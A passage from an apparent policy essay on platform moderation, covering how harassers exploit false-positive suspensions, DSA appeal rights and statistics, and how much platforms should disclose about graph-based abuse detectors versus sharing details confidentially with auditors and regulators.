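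Levy and Robinson also suggest judging a false positive by what an attacker gains from causing it. They discuss scanning for illegal images, where someone could send a misleading image to get another person investigated, but the flag must pass several independent checks before any referral to the police. A harasser who causes a false positive benefits much sooner, because even a two-day suspension silences the victim. Platforms should therefore review a flag before restricting the account, except perhaps where there is an urgent threat.

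Appeals can correct false accusations and some missed abuse. Under the DSA, platforms must explain a suspension and disclose whether they used automation. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. People who reported abuse can also challenge a decision not to act, but victims can do this only if they noticed the abuse and reported it.

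The explanation has to be specific enough for the user to contest it. If a platform suspends someone partly because they are connected to hostile accounts, they can't point out that those accounts were attacking them unless they know that their connections affected the decision. York and McSherry likewise recommend letting users provide context when they appeal, and having people make the final decision.

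Appeal results are a useful warning sign but a poor measure of accuracy. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more harmless content. The increase doesn't show how much more, because many people never appeal. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, published by eucrim, reports that independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the platform decisions in resolved cases. This doesn't mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people are more likely to pursue a dispute they expect to win.

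### Disclosure and secrecy

York and McSherry argue that companies must be open about when and how they use automation, and that the public shouldn't have to take its quality on trust. They cite leaked documents, according to which Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Users and outside researchers can't press a company to correct errors like these if it keeps them secret.

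The argument for secrecy is that abusers read the same reports. If a platform reveals that mutual follows count heavily and replies don't, an abuser knows which links to collect. Facebook has seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours, which suggests the concern is real.

Secrecy is weak protection by itself. In the fake news experiments, attackers who didn't know how the detectors built their graphs still reversed most correct verdicts on fake posts in nearly every test. An assurance case should assume that the attacker will eventually learn the general design, and should not depend on any delay that secrecy provides.

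The two sides also disagree less than it first appears, because they are mostly concerned with different information. None of York and McSherry's eight recommendations asks companies to publish exact thresholds or learned weights. A platform could divide the information like this:

| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Whether connections affect moderation, and what a high score can lead to | Everyone |
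| Recall, false positive rates and appeal results, including by language and for new accounts | Everyone |
| How recall falls as an attacker adds accounts | Auditors immediately, and the public once the platform has fixed the worst weaknesses |
| Exact features, thresholds and successful attacks | Auditors and regulators |

The third row is the hardest to settle. Publishing that three accounts can halve the classifier's recall would tell abusers how many to buy, but keeping it secret indefinitely would let the platform ignore the problem. A set deadline for publication would give the platform time to fix the weakness and a reason to do so.

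The DSA already provides for confidential access. Regulators can require a large platform to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, and auditors can examine the systems directly. If publishing part of an audit or risk report would create a serious security weakness, the platform may remove that part from the public version, but it must send regulators the complete report and explain the removal.

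Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks. If a request would endanger a platform's security, the platform may ask the regulator to change it, but must propose another way to provide suitable data. Davy notes that this system is now running but that it is too early to know what researchers will learn from it.

Confidential access works only if the people who have it test for the right problem. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, and the audit criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks. A regulator could reduce this weakness by requesting the same few results from every large platform that uses connections between accounts to moderate content, such as recall when an attacker adds one, three or ten accounts, and the false positive rate among victims of pile-ons. The method could stay confidential while the public learned whether an independent team ran the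 test and whether the platform met its stated limits.
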